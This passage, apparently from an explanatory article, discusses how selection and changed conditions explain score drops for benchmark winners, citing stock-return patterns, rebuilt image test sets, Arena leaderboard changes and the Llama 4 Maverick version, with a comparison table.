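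Measuring some of the losers again helps separate the effect of changed conditions from the effect of selection. Suppose the winner's score drops from 80 to 74, while randomly chosen candidates drop from 70 to 67. If the change in conditions affected all candidates equally, it accounts for 3 points of the winner's drop, and selection accounts for the other 3.

Timing can also help separate selection from other causes of lower returns. In 2016, McLean and Pontiff followed 97 published patterns that had predicted stock returns. Returns were 26% lower in the period after the original data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. Selection can explain at most about a 26% fall, because investors had not yet read the papers. The further fall probably came from investors trading on the published patterns, which changed the prices the strategies relied on.

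Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks and found that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. Models that scored higher on the old tests still did better on the new ones, and by a wider margin. Their lead should have shrunk if years of selection had mainly rewarded luck, so accuracy probably fell because the new images were harder.

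According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes in May 2026 from a new source whose prompts are longer, harder and more often about coding. A model's score can therefore change even if the model stays the same and its earlier score was not affected by luck.

Sometimes the tested product differs from the released one. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that did well on the leaderboard in 2025 was experimental, and Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operator as saying Meta should have made clear that this version was customized for human preference. A lower score for the public version would therefore be weak evidence of selection bias. Arena now requires developers who publish a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

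### Why the gaps differ

The number of tries explains little of the difference between these cases. The voting competition had about 1,300 times as many submissions as Meta had private versions, but its κ_N is only about twice as large (4.1 versus 2.0). The size of the error in each score relative to the real differences between candidates matters much more.

| Search | Number of tries | Error compared with real differences | Fresh measurement | Gap |
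|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Kaggle competitions | Up to 35,000 | Very small | Private test items | About 1 point or less |
| Private versions on Arena | Up to 27 found | Small if versions differ by 20 points | Votes after release | 4 to 13 points expected from luck |
| Product tests | Often hundreds | Often large | Holdout group | Raw sum too high at Airbnb |
| Bank trading strategies | Unknown | Probably large | Live returns | Median Sharpe ratio down 73% |

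Suppose the submissions to the voting competition had true accuracies with a standard deviation of 2 points. The error was at most 0.1 points, so the reliability would be above 0.99, and luck would account for almost none of the winner's lead. If true Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3, a five-year backtest has a reliability of 0.31, and luck accounts for 69% of the winner's lead over the average strategy.

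A competition organizer can also collect more test items, and Arena can collect more votes. A trader is limited to the price history that exists, and the older prices may come from a time when the market worked differently.
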